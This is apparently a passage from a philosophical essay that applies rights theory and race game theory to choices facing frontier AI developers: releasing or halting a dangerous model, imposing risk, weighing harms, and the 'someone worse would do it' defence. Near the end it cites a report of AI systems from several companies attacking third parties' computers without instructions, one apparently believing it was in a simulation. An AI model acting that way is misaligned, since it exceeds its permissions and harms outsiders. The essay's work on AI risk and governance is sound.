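A delay classified as a failure to aid can still have serious consequences. If a system would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 deaths that the system would have prevented. To decide whether the delay is justified, the board should know what danger it would avoid, and whether a narrower system, built only for drug research, could find the cure without that danger.

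A company can also take on stronger duties by making people depend on it. Abbate discusses the philosopher Clare Palmer's claim that people who destroy coyotes' hunting grounds to build houses owe the coyotes assistance. If hospitals have dismissed staff because they rely on a developer's model, withdrawing it overnight is worse than never having offered it. Stopping the next training run need not harm the hospitals in this way, because the developer can keep its existing model in service.

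### Rights against risk

In most of the examples so far, somebody suffers harm. But AI developers usually impose risks, and most of the people they endanger may never be harmed. A right against harm doesn't determine what these people can object to while they are only at risk.

If everyone had an absolute right against every risk, nobody could drive, since even a careful driver might kill a pedestrian. Waisman observes in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual* that building skyscrapers, making drugs and running power plants also expose workers, consumers or bystanders to real risks of death. People widely tolerate such risks if whoever creates them takes reasonable precautions, but they don't agree on what "reasonable" means.

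If people had no right against being put at risk, too much would be permitted. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. She has suffered no harm, but it's hard to believe he didn't wrong her.

A compromise that allows only risks below some threshold, such as one chance in a million of killing a given person, doesn't limit the total risk that person faces. If a thousand companies each impose a separate risk of that size, her total risk is about one in a thousand. Capping the total instead wouldn't settle which company should stop. Either threshold also treats a rescue helicopter and a firework display alike if they are equally dangerous.

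Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) looks for principles that respect the rights of both the people at risk and those who impose the risks. A total ban on imposing risks would ignore the rights of the second group, which includes everyone who drives. Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) reconciles the two groups' claims differently, starting from a pro tanto right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we are both better off with roads. Someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, but the system has to work to her advantage too.

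Hansson's test explains why the revolver is wrong, since the sleeping stranger gets nothing from the game. Under the same test, an AI developer must show more than that the total benefits outweigh the total risks. A system may bring large profits to its owners and cheap software to its customers, but someone without internet access bears part of the risk and may receive nothing. The rules of the exchange must also be fair. A developer that decides alone how much danger is acceptable and how much of the benefit to share is not bound by common rules in the way that drivers are bound by a speed limit.

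The weak point of Hansson's test is the choice of system. A developer could say that technology as a whole has made almost everyone better off, and that its next training run is part of technology. A category that broad could justify nearly anything. A sensible restriction is to ask whether people could keep the benefits of the wider system without this particular risk. They can have vaccines and electricity whether or not the developer trains its next model. Even then, people will disagree about whether the exchange benefits them. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a small chance of catastrophe for a chance of treatment, while a healthy parent of young children might refuse. The test gives no way to decide whose attitude to risk should prevail.

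Regan was stricter about testing the safety of new products. According to Edwards, Regan argued that companies should not test drugs for toxicity on animals, because the animals never volunteered to take the risk. More generally, people who want the benefit of a risky product may not shift its risks onto others who haven't chosen them. Edwards objects that the dog in Regan's lifeboat didn't volunteer to go to sea. If lack of consent is irrelevant there, he argues, it should also be irrelevant in the laboratory.

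Regan could answer that the dog was already in danger when the boat began to sink. The passengers decided who would bear an existing danger, whereas the laboratory endangers an animal that was safe. This distinction matters a great deal for AI. If rivals would endanger the public anyway, a developer may say that it is choosing between dangers for people who are already at risk. If they wouldn't, it is endangering people who were safe. Even in the first case, the public is at risk because of what AI companies are doing, perhaps including this one, so the comparison with an accident at sea makes the developer's position look better than it is.

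Governments sometimes shift risks deliberately. During the Second World War, British intelligence fed Germany false reports of where its flying bombs were landing, so that later bombs would fall short of central London. This could save lives overall while killing people in the suburbs who would otherwise have survived. Burri uses the case to ask when a government may put some of its population at more risk to reduce the risk to others. A government answers to both groups, whereas a company that moves a risk from its customers to bystanders does not answer to the bystanders, which makes the transfer harder to defend.

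### Five options for a developer

Suppose the developer has already trained a system that is very good at drug research and breaking into computers. It can release the system to everyone, release it to a few vetted customers, use it only inside the company, sell exclusive control to a government, or stop work on it and lock it away. The table sorts these options, assuming the case is otherwise ordinary.

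| Option | Who faces the danger | Who has consented | Who gains | Main duty at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Users, and anyone whom criminals could attack with the system | Users, if they understand the risks; bystanders have not | The company, users, and patients if research speeds up | Not to harm; to protect people from misuse |
| Limited release | Vetted customers, and the public if vetting or security fails | The vetted customers only | The company and those customers; others if they share the results | To protect people from misuse |
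| Internal use only | Staff, and the public if the system escapes or thieves copy it | Staff, to some extent | Mainly the company | Not to impose risk without a fair return |
| Sale to a government | Its opponents at home and abroad, and the public if security fails | Its citizens at most indirectly; foreigners have not | The company, the government, and perhaps its citizens | Not to assist in harm; to protect people from the buyer |
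| Stopping | Patients who would have had treatment, and anyone whom the system would have defended | Nobody | People whom the system would have endangered, and possibly rivals | To aid; to protect people from rivals |

Internal use still exposes outsiders to the risk that the system will be stolen or that the company will lose control of it, and they may get nothing in return. By Hansson's test, it can therefore be harder to justify than a limited release to hospitals, even though it looks more cautious. The company could make internal use easier to justify by using the system to find security flaws and sharing the fixes with everyone.

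How to classify a sale to a government depends on what the government wants the system for. If the developer knows that it will be used to hunt dissidents, the developer would be helping to treat people as mere obstacles, and Regan's theory rules out the sale. A contract that limits the system to defending hospitals and power stations would be a different option and should have its own row. Full release should also be split into separate rows if one version of it is a covert experiment on the public.

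Stopping is the only option in the table that creates no new danger of harm from the system itself, but that doesn't automatically make it the best choice. Rejecting every option that involves any infringement would mean stopping in almost every case, however many people the system could save and however small the risk. Regan's absolute right rules out only options that treat people as mere resources. For the rest, the board has to compare how many people each option endangers and how badly. It should keep the columns about consent and gain beside those numbers, because the victims of two options with the same expected deaths can have very different complaints.

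### People and systems whose claims are uncertain

The table leaves out people who don't yet exist. Some of their claims are fairly easy to recognise. If a company buries poison that will leak in thirty years, it endangers children who haven't been born, and the harm to them is no less serious because nobody could identify them when the poison was buried. Future people can't consent, so the board can't use consent to justify exposing them to a long-lasting risk.

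A powerful technology changes where people live and whom they meet, so in time it changes who is born. Someone who owes her existence to the decision to build it may live in a damaged world, yet the decision did not make her worse off, since without it she would not exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It's a serious difficulty for the definition of harm that DeGrazia and Millum use, although one can reply that an action may violate a person's rights without making her worse off.

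If an AI system killed everyone, many people would never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can have claims, so rights theory may give little weight to what some consider the greatest loss in an extinction. The people alive at the time would have very strong claims not to die, but a board that cares about the loss of future generations has to count that loss separately, as a bad consequence.

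The AI system itself might have claims too. Regan holds that a being has inherent value if it is a subject-of-a-life, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it. He leaves open whether this is also necessary for inherent value. Nobody has established that any current AI system meets this criterion. Among animals, Regan argues from mammals at least a year old because they are clear cases, but he allows that birds and fish might qualify.

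Even if some AI systems qualified for rights, those rights might not be as strong as ours. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, accepts that some animals have moral rights but disputes Regan's claim that these must be as strong as human rights. DeGrazia and Millum give rights of partial strength to animals with some awareness of themselves over time. A board that is unsure about its model could record a possible claim of uncertain strength and decide later what precautions would be reasonable. It would then have to reconsider the table, because stopping might mean deleting the system and full release might mean running millions of copies of it. Asking the system for its consent wouldn't settle much, since the developer trained it to give the answers it gives.

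## Ranking the options by number and by the worst-off

After the board rules out every option that treats people as mere resources, each remaining option may still harm someone innocent. Regan's two principles for choosing among such options both begin with "special considerations aside".

The miniride principle (short for "minimize overriding") applies when everyone affected would suffer a comparable harm. If we must override the rights of either a few innocent people or many, we should override the rights of the few. The worse-off principle applies when the harms are unequal. If the few would end up worse off under one option than any of the many would under the other, we should override the rights of the many, however numerous they are.

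In *Animal Rights*, Rowlands illustrates the miniride principle with a mining accident. A cave-in traps 51 miners, who will all die soon without help. Fifty are on the pit floor and one is in the shaft above them. Rescuers can reach the fifty in time only by blasting through the shaft, which will kill the man in it. They could dig him out instead, but the fifty would die in the meantime. Everyone faces death, so the rescuers should blast.

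Now suppose the mine has stabilised. Digging out the lone man would leave the fifty alive but frightened for another 48 hours, several of them with broken legs. His death would be worse than anything the others face, so by the worse-off principle the rescuers should dig him out.

### Why equal respect might require both

Regan derives both principles from equal respect. As Rowlands reconstructs the argument, all the miners have an equal right not to be harmed. If rescuers let fifty men die to save one, they would give that man's right more weight than each of the others'.

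Equal respect means counting equal harms equally, so a case of flu should not count as much as a death. Rowlands compares one person's death with 999 non-fatal cases of flu. The misery of the flu cases might add up to more than the harm of the death, but nobody suffers that total. Regan would spare the person facing death, because that person would lose more than any of the 999. He rejects minimizing total harm because it treats people as containers for harms and benefits.

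The lone miner could use this argument too, since nobody suffers the sum of fifty deaths either. He could ask for an equal chance of rescue, perhaps by the toss of a coin. The philosopher John Taurek defended roughly this view in the 1970s. The usual answer is that rescuers would also toss a coin between one man and one man, so the other 49 would have made no difference to the decision. The lone man's claim balances the claim of one man on the pit floor, which leaves 49 equally strong claims for saving the larger group. This reasoning doesn't apply to the flu, because no single case of flu balances a death.

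### Special considerations

Rowlands supposes that the fifty miners had kidnapped the lone man to profit from his labour, or that they had all signed a request for rescuers to save him first. Either would suspend the miniride principle, because the kidnapping is a past injustice and the request is a voluntary act. Acquired duties can matter too, such as a doctor's duty to her own patients or a developer's duty to hospitals it persuaded to rely on its model.

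People also enter business voluntarily. Regan argues that anyone who enters a competitive business accepts the risk of failure, and that nobody is obliged to buy from them. A cattle farmer therefore can't object to people giving up meat on the grounds that his ruin would be worse than the harm to any one animal. The same goes for an AI company's investors. If a pause would bankrupt the company, the board can record the shareholders' loss, but it can't give that loss the weight it would give to harm to people trapped underground.

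Regan's liberty principle would not help the company much either. It allows innocent individuals to act to avoid becoming worse off, even if this harms others, provided they treat everyone involved with respect. Rowlands explains that the harm they avoid for themselves must be worse than the harm they would do to the others. A company facing bankruptcy would have to show that bankruptcy is worse for its owners than death is for the people it might kill.

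Knowing that a special consideration suspends a principle doesn't settle what to do. If the fifty are kidnappers, perhaps the rescuers must save the victim, or each kidnapper's claim merely counts for less. A board that relies on the clause should write down how much weight it gives the special consideration and why. Otherwise it could use the clause to excuse any ranking it liked.

### Raising the smaller harm

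Suppose a hospital's AI model has a fault that careful testing missed, and some patients will suffer whichever way the developer repairs it. Repair X will kill one patient, a loss of 100 units of welfare. Repair Y will give 1,000 other patients a painful complication that soon heals, a loss of 1 unit each. The total loss is 100 units under X and 1,000 under Y, so a developer that ranked by totals would choose X. A developer that followed the worse-off principle would choose Y, because then nobody loses more than 1 unit.

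Most people would probably choose Y, but they may change their minds as the loss to each of the 1,000 patients grows. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show which repair ranks first under each method.

| Loss to each of the 1,000 under Y | What it might be | Total loss under Y | By totals | By Regan's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complication that soon heals | 1,000 | X | Y |
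| 10 | Lasting pain in one hand | 10,000 | X | Y |
| 50 | Paralysis from the waist down | 50,000 | X | Y |
| 99 | Death, with slightly less life left to lose | 99,000 | X | Y |
| 100 | Death, with as much to lose as the one patient | 100,000 | X | X |

Some readers will begin to object at 10 units. At 50 most readers probably will, since the developer would be paralysing a thousand people to save one. At 99 the recommendation is very hard to believe, because a thousand people would die to save someone who is perhaps six months younger. At 100 the harms become comparable, so the miniride principle applies and the recommendation changes to saving the thousand.

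According to Abbate's *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, Regan calls two harms comparable when they "detract equally" from welfare. He could avoid the sudden flip with a looser definition, but he would then need a rule for how close two harms must be to count as comparable.

Supporters of adding up harms object that if no number of small harms can outweigh a death, it would be wrong to kill one person to prevent a billion headaches. Abbate, in *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm*, accepts this conclusion. Yet almost everyone accepts speed limits high enough to save millions of people a few minutes, even though some people die as a result. A defender of Regan can answer that setting a speed limit may be a different kind of choice, because it gives each traveller a small risk and doesn't select a victim.

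### The lifeboat

In Regan's dispute with Singer, a lifeboat holds four normal adults and a dog, and will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan uses the worse-off principle to argue that it should be the dog. On his view, all five have equal inherent value, but death harms each by taking away opportunities for satisfaction, and he takes it as obvious that a human loses more of these.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1985), he added that it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. He said the same of throwing out a million humans to save one dog, if each human had less to lose by dying than the dog did. The rule is to save whoever would suffer the greater individual harm, human or not.

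Singer replied that this allows far more animal experiments than utilitarianism does. If dogs and humans had the same fatal disease and only lethal experiments could produce a cure, Regan would have to prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one human. A utilitarian who added up the dogs' losses would refuse once the number of dogs was large enough. The critical web page *Regan Answered* objects more generally that, under the rights view, no total harm is too great to cause in order to prevent a greater harm to one individual.

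Edwards objects to Regan's comparison between the dog and the human. Regan counts only lost satisfactions when he explains why the human's death is worse. But death also destroys the individual, and if all individuals have equal inherent value, the dog and the human lose equally in that respect. Edwards thinks someone who took this equality seriously would have everyone, including the dog, draw straws. He would instead give up the equality and say the human has more inherent worth.

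He also mentions Judith Barad-Andrade's version of the case, in which the humans are friendless cynics who spend their free time watching television. The dog has puppies waiting for her and a family she loves, and recently rescued a child from a fire. If opportunities for satisfaction decide who goes overboard, it's no longer clear that the dog should.

In his 2004 preface, Regan separates the inherent value of an individual from the value of its life, meaning how much it loses by dying. Two people can matter equally even though one has more to lose. A nurse who treats a heart attack before a sprained wrist doesn't think the first patient is a more valuable person. This answers the charge of contradiction, but Edwards still has a point. Because the inherent values are equal, only satisfactions are left to decide the case, and the passengers start to look like the receptacles Regan said they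 were not.

Edwards then asks why Regan won't add satisfactions across individuals, given that he adds them up within one life. Regan has a better answer here. If a woman endures a painful operation to gain ten years of life, she also gets the benefit, but if a thousand people each gain a little from her death, nothing compensates her. One can compare her loss with each of their gains without adding the gains together.

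Abbate's criticism concerns which humans would win such comparisons. In 2004 Regan added that rational beings have an extra source of satisfaction in thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate argues that this favours people, often men, who reason from abstract principles over people who find more satisfaction in caring for those close to them. It also favours privileged people over oppressed people, who have had fewer opportunities of most kinds.

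Abbate considers how Regan could reply. He could say that research on whether men and women reason differently about morality has had conflicting results, and that anyone who can reason impartially has the opportunity even if she doesn't use it. He also said that differences in the value of lives matter only in extreme cases. But none of this helps someone who has fewer opportunities because she is poor. By Regan's measure her death may be a smaller loss, and that would count against her in an extreme case. Abbate suggests that Regan stop comparing the value of lives altogether.

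A board could follow this advice, at least for humans, by counting every human death as 100 units regardless of the victim's income, talents or age. This would remove the absurd result at 99 units, because all human deaths would be comparable, but it wouldn't help with the case of the thousand paralysed patients. It would also mean treating the deaths of a child and a man of ninety-five as equal losses, which many people would reject.

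### Counting only the claims that are close enough

Critics argue that the most plausible repairs to Regan's principles would lead him back towards utilitarianism. Suppose he concedes that a thousand cases of paralysis outweigh one death. He then has to decide how many cases it takes, which seems to require giving the two harms weights and adding them up. If he does this for paralysis, he needs a reason not to do it for lost fingers, and eventually for headaches.

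Limited aggregation is a middle position between adding up everyone's claims and considering only the strongest. In the version that the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she stands to lose and how badly off she would be. A claim counts only if no competing claim is much stronger. One then adds up the claims that count for each option and chooses the option with the largest sum.

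Voorhoeve decides which claims are close enough by considering what people may do for themselves. A woman might be permitted to prevent her own paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, so a claim to avoid paralysis can compete with a claim to be saved from death. A claim to avoid a headache can't, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

In the hospital case, suppose a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it. Losses of 1 or 10 units then don't count against a death, and the developer should choose Y, as Regan would. Losses of 50 units do count, and a thousand of them total 50,000 units against 100, so the developer should choose X. At both ends of the table, this rule gives the answer that most readers probably think is right. In the lifeboat, no number of dogs would outweigh a human if each dog lost 10 units by dying, but three dogs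 would if each lost 50.

The cut-off creates its own problem. Three people who would each lose 50 units outweigh one who would lose 100, but a million people who would each lose 49 do not. The board could soften this by giving weaker claims gradually less weight. But enough headaches will still outweigh a death unless the weight falls to zero at some point.

Comparing groups in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose the developer can protect only one of three groups: one person who would lose 100 units, three who would lose 50 each, or seven who would lose 25 each. The three outweigh the one by 150 to 100, and the seven outweigh the three by 175 to 150. But the one outweighs the seven, because a loss of 25 is less than half of a loss of 100.

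Voorhoeve avoids the circle by letting all the available options determine which claims count. While the developer can still save the person who would lose 100, the claims of the seven don't count, so it should protect the three. If it then learns that it can't save that person, the claims of the seven count again and it should protect them. It's odd that losing an option the developer wasn't going to take changes which group it should protect. An incomplete list of options could therefore lead the board to protect the wrong group.

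Even so, these difficulties seem less serious than having to paralyse a thousand people to save one, or to kill someone to prevent headaches. The repair involves some adding up of harms across people, as utilitarianism does, but it doesn't require accepting utilitarianism in full.

### Prospects or outcomes

A developer usually doesn't know who will be harmed. Suppose one option gives each of a million people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and another is certain to harm 5,000 different people by 20 units each, perhaps through the loss of a hand. If the risks are independent, about 100 people will die under the first option, though nobody can tell in advance who.

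| | A million people at risk | A certain loss to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss for any one person | 0.01 units | 20 units |
| Largest loss that someone will almost certainly suffer | 100 units | 20 units |
| Expected total loss | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |

The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging an option by the prospects it gives each person. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100 units is an expected loss of 0.01 units, and anyone choosing between that risk and losing a hand would sensibly take the risk. On this view, the board should impose the risk. If it judges by how people end up, it should instead impose the certain loss, because about 100 people would otherwise die and each would be worse off than anyone who loses a hand.

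Ranking by expected totals and ranking by prospects both favor imposing the risk of death here, but only because of the numbers used. If the 5,000 people lost 1 unit each, their total loss would be 5,000 units, and a board ranking by totals would choose that option, while one ranking by prospects would still impose the risk of death.

The argument for judging the options by their outcomes is that the deaths are practically certain. Suppose a sealed envelope lists the people who will die. If the board opened it, it would have to choose between about a hundred deaths and 5,000 lost hands, and the worse-off principle would require it to prevent the deaths. It seems strange that leaving the envelope shut could make it permissible to let these people die.

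Frick's supporters can answer that there is no envelope, and that people have to justify their choices with the information they have. Building bridges and vaccinating children will also kill someone if enough people are involved, and the harms they prevent are often less serious than death. A government that judged only by the worst outcome for anyone would have to give up many activities that almost everyone wants.

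Judging by prospects may permit too much, however. A company could choose 100 people from a million by lottery and use them in a lethal experiment. Each person's chance of death would be the same 1 in 10,000. Frick answers that the company would eventually have to do something to an identified person that it couldn't justify to her, so it can't justify holding the lottery either. Releasing a product needn't involve such a step. But if the company learns after release which customers are likely to die, it can no longer defend itself by citing the odds they faced at the start.

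An average risk can also hide much greater danger to a few people. Suppose that 200 of the million have a rare heart condition that gives each of them a one in two chance of death, and that everyone else is safe. The expected number of deaths is still 100, but the largest expected loss for one person is now 50 units, so judging by prospects now favours the certain loss of 20 units. A developer that never tested for the condition would have reached the opposite conclusion. If the board judges by prospects, it should therefore pay for tests that could show who is most at risk, so that it can't justify a risk by failing to investigate it.

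Limited aggregation doesn't settle the dispute, because the result depends on the cut-off. If the board judges by outcomes and counts only claims at least half as strong as the strongest, the lost hands don't count against the deaths. If it lowers the cut-off to a fifth, the lost hands do count, and their total of 100,000 units outweighs the 10,000 units lost in deaths.

Judging a risk by each person's chances beforehand seems better when the risk falls fairly evenly on people who gain something from it. When the company could find out who the victims will be, or shifts the risk onto people who get nothing in return, the likely deaths should count for more than each person's small chance of dying.

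### When everyone might die

Now suppose that a single failure, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would kill all one million people. Each person's risk of death and the expected number of deaths are the same as before, but there is a 99.99% chance that nobody dies. A board that cared only about the probability that anyone dies would prefer this gamble to a hundred almost certain deaths. Many people would consider the gamble worse because it could destroy whole towns and leave no relatives to mourn or neighbours to rebuild, a harm that a ranking based on individual losses leaves out.

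Judging by prospects leads to worse mistakes when the danger is extinction. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and cancelling it would cause one person a loss of 1 unit. Each person's expected loss from the run is 0.1 units. A board minimizing the largest expected loss to any individual would go ahead, even though the expected number of deaths is 8 million. Limited aggregation with a cut-off of half wouldn't stop the run, because 0.1 is a tenth of 1.

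A board that judges by outcomes also needs to count the people affected. Otherwise it would have to weigh a small chance of a very bad outcome against one person's near-certain minor loss without the number of deaths, which makes the choice obvious. The expected total loss is 800 million units in the first case and 1 in the second. So a board considering a risk of extinction should always record the expected number of deaths, even if it rejects adding up losses as a general method.

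If the catastrophe is certain unless the developer acts, the miniride principle gives a clearer answer. Suppose everyone will die unless the developer shuts down a power grid, and the shutdown will kill 1,000 hospital patients. The developer should shut down the grid, because death is a comparable harm for everyone and the patients would die either way.

The worse-off principle is less reassuring, because under it one death outweighs any number of lost jobs as decisively as 8 billion deaths would. Taken literally, it also requires the company to let everyone die if the only way to prevent extinction would leave one innocent person worse off than dead, perhaps in unending agony.

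### When the harm could be avoided

Regan applies both principles only to what he calls prevention cases, in which some innocent individual will be harmed whatever we do, even if we do nothing. The lifeboat case qualifies because all five aboard will drown if nobody acts, but laboratory research does not.

The principles need this restriction because they are for distributing a harm that is already coming. Without it, a surgeon could cite the miniride principle to justify killing a healthy visitor and using her organs to save five patients, which the right to respectful treatment is meant to rule out.

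Abbate also describes prevention cases more strictly, as cases where the individual we harm would have been harmed even if we had done nothing. Suppose an AI system has lost control of a cargo plane that will crash into a city, and an engineer can divert it only to a village. Regan's wording covers this case because someone innocent will die whatever she does, but the stricter description excludes it because the villagers are safe unless she diverts the plane. A developer whose model would endanger people who are now safe should therefore not assume that the miniride principle applies just because there is a greater danger elsewhere.

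Regan assumes that nobody is in the lifeboat because of a past violation of rights. Singer, borrowing an objection from Jamieson, replies that we don't ask whether drowning people fell or were pushed before we pull them into a boat. This seems right about whom to rescue, but if one of the passengers had pushed others in, it would be reasonable to ask him to bear more of the loss. Likewise, if AI companies created a danger together, they have a weaker claim than the public to protection from loss.

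Some harms seem justified even outside prevention cases. In one of Abbate's examples, Mary, who is severely cognitively disabled, has a vial of medicine that could save a hundred people, and begins to pour it down the drain. Sam can stop her only by tackling her. Mary would be safe if he did nothing, but it's hard to believe that he should let a hundred people die to spare her a fall. The example supports an exception for minor harms but leaves open whether there is one for killing.

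Abbate also discusses Impossible Foods, which tested an ingredient of its plant-based burger on 188 rats. The company said it needed the test to satisfy US regulators before it could sell the burger widely. Its chief executive opposed animal research but said the company "chose the least objectionable of the two choices available to us". Abbate argues that the test may have been permissible, or even obligatory, if the burger would save vastly more animals from factory farms. Regan's published view was that animal research remains unjust even when it would prevent greater harm to a larger number.

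A developer that trains a dangerous model to keep a worse company from leading is in a similar position to Impossible Foods, because it endangers some individuals to reduce a wrong that others are committing. It has a better argument than Impossible Foods if the people it endangers are already at risk from the rival and its own model would make them safer.

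## Testing the claim that someone worse would do it anyway

A developer that trains a dangerous model to keep a worse company from leading has to be right about what the worse company would do. "If we don't, someone worse will" is probably the most common defence of frontier AI development. Anthropic gave a short version in autumn 2026, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz includes the remark in a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

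Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If the careful developer doesn't train the model, a rival will train a similar one.
2. The rival would do so more dangerously.
3. If the careful developer goes ahead, the rival will do less harm than it otherwise would.
4. The careful developer has no better way of reducing that harm.
5. A developer may join a condemned practice when staying out would leave people in more danger.

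People who use the argument usually state its first two premises and leave out the rest. Evidence about rivals could refute any premise except the last, which is about duty.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to a chemist without scruples who would probably push the research harder. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, and that utilitarians are wrong to count George's opposition to such weapons,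 which is part of who he is, as just one more preference in the total.

Williams kept the facts simple so that he could concentrate on this objection. There is one vacancy, the colleague knows who would otherwise fill it, and the keener chemist can't take the job if George does. But when a careful developer starts a training run, its rivals can still start their own.

A careful developer that goes ahead may hold back a less careful rival by winning customers or researchers the rival needed, or by reaching some decisive capability first. But it might also show rivals what is possible, convince investors to put another hundred billion dollars into the field, and train engineers who later leave for a competitor. So the claim that going ahead reduces the rival's harm needs its own evidence, though people defend it less often than the argument's other premises.

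An employee deciding whether to join a frontier developer is closer to George's position, because only one person can fill the post. Her effect is roughly the difference between her work and the next-best applicant's, but it also depends on where that applicant goes instead. If George takes the job, the keen chemist may apply to another weapons laboratory. Similarly, if a cautious engineer takes a job at a cautious company, the reckless engineer who came second may join a reckless one, where nobody restrains him.

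The claim that someone worse would do it anyway also leaves open when they would do it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a leader that stopped would probably delay a given capability by some months. That could be enough time to finish testing a safety method or pass a law, though the delay may achieve very little if rivals spend it catching up.

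A rival can also be close behind without racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. They advise the United States to avoid provoking a race that all humanity could lose. If they are right, an American developer that cites China to justify its own work may, like Cohen's kidnapper, be helping to make its premise true. Their claim concerns intentions, which are hard to observe and can change within a year. It also doesn't weaken the argument when the feared rival is another American company.

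Even if a rival would go ahead, the developer still has to show that the rival is worse, and the record of 2026 doesn't clearly separate the leading companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, systems from several AI companies attacked third parties' computers without instructions to do so. The article treats an OpenAI model that knew what it was doing as more alarming than an Anthropic model that wrongly believed it was in a simulation. This is some evidence of a difference between the two companies, but it is weak evidence about which would make the safer superintelligence, since neither has built one.

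### A small model with invented numbers

Even if all the factual premises are partly true, a board needs to know whether they are true enough to support the argument. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer is first to build a very powerful system, 20% if a rival is first, and 5% if they all slow down. Suppose also that the careful developer has a 40% chance of being first. These numbers are invented, and only the relationship between them matters here.

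If it continues and nobody slows down, the risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

If it stops, the result depends on the chance that the others follow, s. The risk in percentage points is

5s + 20(1 − s) = 20 − 15s.

Stopping is therefore less dangerous than continuing when 20 − 15s is below 16, that is, when s is above 4/15, or about 27%. A board that is sure nobody would follow should continue if it cares only about this risk, and a board that puts the chance at one in three should stop.

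Suppose that the developer's own progress makes its rivals hurry, so that their risk is 22% if it continues but stays at 20% if it stops. Continuing then carries a risk of 17.2%, and the threshold falls to about 19%. The table changes one assumption at a time from the original case.

| Assumption | Risk if the developer continues | Stopping is safer if the chance that others follow exceeds |
|---|---|---|
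| Original numbers | 16% | 27% |
| Continuing raises the rivals' risk to 22% | 17.2% | 19% |
| The developer's own risk is 15%, not 10% | 18% | 13% |
| The developer has a 10% chance of being first | 19% | 7% |
| The developer has an 80% chance of being first | 12% | 53% |
| The developer and its rivals all have a risk of 15% | 15% | 0% |

In the last case the developer is no safer than anyone else, so the argument that someone worse would do it anyway fails completely, and any chance that others follow is a reason to stop. The threshold for stopping also depends heavily on how careful the developer really is, and it halves if the developer has underestimated its own risk by five percentage points. A developer will have trouble noticing this mistake because most of the people who estimate its risk chose to work there.

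A company with little chance of winning has less to lose by stopping, so a smaller chance that others will follow is enough to justify it, but others are also less likely to follow. The leader has more reason to continue but would probably have more influence if it stopped. Because a developer's chance of being first also affects s, a board can't read its answer directly from the table.

Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley used similar numbers to defend Anthropic. He argued that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when you build the system quickly and only about 60% when anyone else does. In the model, these are risks of 20% and 40%. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of being first, a general slowdown carries a 5% risk, and s is the chance that stopping leads to such a slowdown. Continuing then carries a 32% risk and stopping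 carries a risk of 40 − 35s percent, so stopping is safer when s exceeds about 23%. His conclusion holds if nobody would follow the company in stopping, but his two figures can't show that nobody would.

The model leaves out the cures that a delay would postpone, and it treats every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who dreads a world run by an authoritarian state could raise the 20% to include that outcome when the rival is Chinese, but should then explain why it's nearly as bad as the others. The board must also set s to the chance that rivals both join a slowdown and keep to it. If half of the rivals that joined would secretly resume, the board should count only the other half.

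### Whether rivals would stop

The small model's weakness is that someone has to guess s. Published models of AI races are attempts to predict from the competitors' own interests whether they would stop.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of this kind. Several teams with different levels of capability compete to build a powerful system. Each decides how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The teams do best collectively by being careful, but each gains from cutting corners if that lets it overtake the others. Having more teams generally makes the race more dangerous. Less obviously, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is just behind knows that cutting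 corners could put it in front. The model assumes, though, that disaster is never worse for a team than losing to an enemy it thoroughly hates, which is a strange assumption if disaster means extinction.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and others, models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. Catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and C can be as large as one likes. The states may be level or one may lead, and a variable σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone could build superintelligence.

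Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states prefer to pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they know racing may ruin them. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to pause, which is Rawls's problem of assurance. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

Which outcome occurs depends on how bad each state thinks catastrophe would be. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

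C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing if both states do the same thing. It will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

If the two states are exactly level, L is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds for C.

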